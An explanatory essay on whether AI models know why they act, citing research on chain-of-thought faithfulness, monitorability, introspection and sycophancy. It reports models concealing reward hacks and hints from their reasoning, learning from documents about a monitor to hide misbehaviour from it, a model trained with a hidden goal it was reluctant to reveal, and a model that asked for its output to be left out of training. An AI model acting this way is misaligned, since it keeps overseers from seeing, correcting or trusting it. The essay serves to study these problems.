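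In another experiment, researchers deleted a model's record of its own answer, which nobody can do to a person's memory. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and then gave them a chance to change their answer. The second message showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place, and sometimes included advice said to come from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the model could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident, even though it added no new information about the city.

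Transcripts make a model more likely to know what it chose. They help it much less to know why, because they contain only the reasons the model gave at the time, which may have been wrong. Anyone who can edit the transcript can also change what the model believes it chose.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The shopper praised the knit after she had chosen, but many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They use this text, called a chain of thought, as input while they write the answer, so it can be part of the computation, like the figures somebody jots down during a long multiplication. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that developers also have other models read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports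 that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

A model's written reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it to do the task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who calculated limits on how many consecutive steps a model of the usual design can compute before it has to write something down. It also cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to hide misbehaviour from a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought.

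On other tasks, the written steps may have little to do with the answer. Anthropic compared what Claude wrote with its internal activity. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that left no trace in its internal activity. When the researchers suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the text could easily have believed that the model had worked as it described in all three cases.

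*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports a related result for primary-school mathematics, where researchers can check every step. Models often reached the right answer through invalid steps, especially on harder problems, although nobody was monitoring them or rewarding them for neat working. If the written steps were the whole computation, an invalid step should usually have made the answer wrong. Some of the errors may have cancelled out, but the models probably reached some of the answers through computation they did not write down.

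Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models leave out something that changed their answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn full marks through an unintended trick. It learned to use the trick almost every time, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the trick in fewer than 2% of its answers.

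This is essentially the method that Nisbett and Wilson used with word pairs, but it can reveal more about a model than about a person. A student who has seen "ocean-moon" can't be tested again as if they hadn't, whereas an experimenter can put one question to a model 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and the model will start afresh each time. Suppose it picks option C 90 times with the hint and 10 times without. By the formula used earlier for groups of students, the share of its C answers with the hint that are due to the hint is (90 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 0.89. That figure describes one model answering one question, so if the model never mentions the hint, most of its explanations for those C answers leave out something that affected its choice.

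An AI system that writes out a chain of thought is more likely to account for its choice accurately than a comparison with people suggests. People seldom write down their reasoning as they go, and their words are less often part of the process that produces the choice. But the AI system's account may still be incomplete.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. UK AISI tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve this way. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model the institute tested, the figure was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

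OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes of this change. Models reason better without writing when their "perplexity" is lower, which means that they are better at predicting ordinary text after the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next))

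A model that always chooses among eight equally likely continuations has a perplexity of 8, and one that has narrowed them to four has a perplexity of 4. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to better unwritten reasoning. Developers want lower perplexity anyway because it makes models more capable, so unwritten reasoning will probably keep improving. Some changes to a model's architecture also help it reason without writing.

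A model could in principle accurately describe reasoning it hasn't written down, as people often can after doing a sum in their heads. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests that models don't do this reliably. As models write down less of their reasoning, they will have less to reread when they explain themselves and will depend more on whatever ability they have to introspect.

Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning on request, though OpenAI reported in March 2026 that they were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability fell with further training and with longer reasoning. In November, OpenAI found that the ability can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and with training on text written by other models. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting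 specified content, according to 凤凰网科技, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute told the models what to omit, so its tests don't measure how often they omit things unprompted.

A model that leaves out a topic because someone told it to isn't confabulating. It has to keep track of the topic in some way to avoid it. As with covert detection in people, failing to mention something is weak evidence of lacking the information. The hint experiments are therefore limited in what they can show about self-knowledge, because some of the models that never mentioned a hint may have represented its influence internally. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from UK AISI's tests that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected.

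### Training a model to report, and checking the report

Researchers can't tell a shopper how much each feature of the stockings influenced her, so they can't train her to report it more accurately. With a language model, they can choose the influences themselves. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, adapting the attribute-weight method that Morris had used to study people choosing homes and films. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights. For example, a model might have learned to give natural light a lot of weight and noise almost none. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute.

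The models were fairly accurate in reporting the weights they had been taught. Training them on examples of accurate reports made them more accurate, and also better at explaining other choices for which they had not been taught any weights.

This is close to the better test that Morris and his colleagues had suggested for people. A model can't guess random weights from what people in general think about flats, so its reports must have depended on something that the training had changed inside it. The model had some causal self-knowledge, whether it had fairly direct access to the weights or worked out what it would choose in a few imaginary cases and reasoned from there, as a person could also do.

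Lindsey (2025) tested for introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced inside a Claude model. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time. When they succeeded, they reported the concept before writing anything that could have given it away, so they can't have found the answer by rereading their own words.

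Lindsey also ran a version of the switched-choice experiment. He inserted a word that made no sense into a model's reply, such as "bread" in answer to a question about a painting, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The transcript contained the same word both times, so the model's answer must have depended on something other than the text. This is evidence for a limited kind of introspection, but it also shows how researchers can mislead a model by altering the internal activity it introspects on.

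Later work suggests that this ability is fragile. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% success rate with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Its performance collapsed when they changed the wording of the question or asked it to pick the planted concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strongly they had planted a concept, answering correctly up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A person who could tell that something was on her mind, but usually not what it was, would have rather poor introspective access.

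Researchers can also study how a model makes things up by examining and changing its internal activity. According to Anthropic, Claude declines to answer factual questions by default. When it recognises a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other activity suppresses this default and lets it answer. When the researchers artificially produced this activity for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The same kind of error can occur without intervention if Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This resembles Hirstein's suggestion that his split-brain patients felt they knew the answer when they didn't. The researchers could test this idea in Claude by switching the activity on and off.

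Inspecting a model can also reveal something it won't say. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity.

Developers can also try to make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its chain of thought. This substantially restored the value of the written reasoning in models where earlier training had damaged it, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three sets of safety tests. But reasoning that helps people predict a choice doesn't necessarily explain it. If the shopper had written "I am going to take the pair on the right", people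 could have predicted her choice without learning why she made it.

AI systems are more likely than people to accurately know the causes of their own behavior, provided that developers choose to train for it, because their self-reports can be trained and checked. The human evidence can't show how much such training would help, because the people studied never received it.

### Learning one's situation by reading

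People learn where they are and what they are doing mostly from experience. A language model can start a conversation with no memory of earlier ones and still know a good deal about itself and its situation. Its instructions may include the facts that it is an AI system, what its job is and who is in charge. Documents in its training data describe how companies build, test and monitor such systems. It can apply these facts to itself without introspection, much as a patient with amnesia could learn from a notice by the bed that he is in hospital.

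The documents a model is trained on can change its behaviour. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2026 study by Haskins and colleagues, who further trained models only on documents describing a monitor. The models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. This did not require them to have encountered the monitor or to identify the causes of their misbehaviour.

*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. It avoided some actions that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training. It also used its own behaviour as evidence of what its training had rewarded. This inference is a kind of causal self-knowledge, but it comes from observing itself as an outsider could, as when Nisbett and Wilson's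 golfer notices that he is grouchy after a bad round.

A language model is therefore more likely to have situational self-knowledge than its weak introspection would suggest. This matters for strategic awareness, because a model may be right about who can switch it off even if it is wrong about how it adds two numbers. But knowledge gained from text can be wrong if the text is outdated or false. Training documents describe the models that existed when they were written, so a new model may mistake facts about an older one for facts about itself. A false instruction may also mislead it about where it is running.

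### Explanations that please

Like people, language models can give sensible explanations of their answers that aren't true, and training could make this worse. The shopper's interviewer could judge whether the knit was a good reason for buying stockings, but not whether it was her reason. Human raters have the same problem when they compare two explanations that a model has given of its own answer. If they prefer the one that sounds more sensible, training will reward the model for sounding sensible. Chacón Sartori makes a similar point using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Developers train language models to write text that people find compelling, which favours lovely explanations.

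Raters' mistakes are also hard to detect afterwards. Wu reversed some of the ratings used to train two reward models. Reversing 10% of them reduced the smaller model's accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to reverse 16% of the ratings for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one, to halve the difference between their scores for better and worse replies. When Wu reversed half of the ratings, which left no information in them, the smaller model tended to give higher scores to longer replies.

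Models also give way to the person they are talking to. In Wu's experiment, some models were correctly told which reply they had chosen, then told that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Many of these models had firmly rejected a false account of the same choices, so they could evidently look up what they had preferred but gave it up anyway.

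Kumaran and colleagues compared this sort of response with what the evidence justified. Suppose a model is 70% confident in option B, and another source that is right 70% of the time recommends A. The model's confidence in B should then become:

(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5

If the source had recommended B, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. In the experiments, models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. If a user disagrees with a model's account of itself, the model may therefore give a new account that fits the user's opinion better than it fits the facts.

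Training can also distort the written reasoning itself. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised for writing down bad intentions kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing a similar effect from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning. Over the run, the share of "reward hacks" (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in its solutions also rose by 26%, so if the number of hacks rose by the same amount, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the training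 process, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before.
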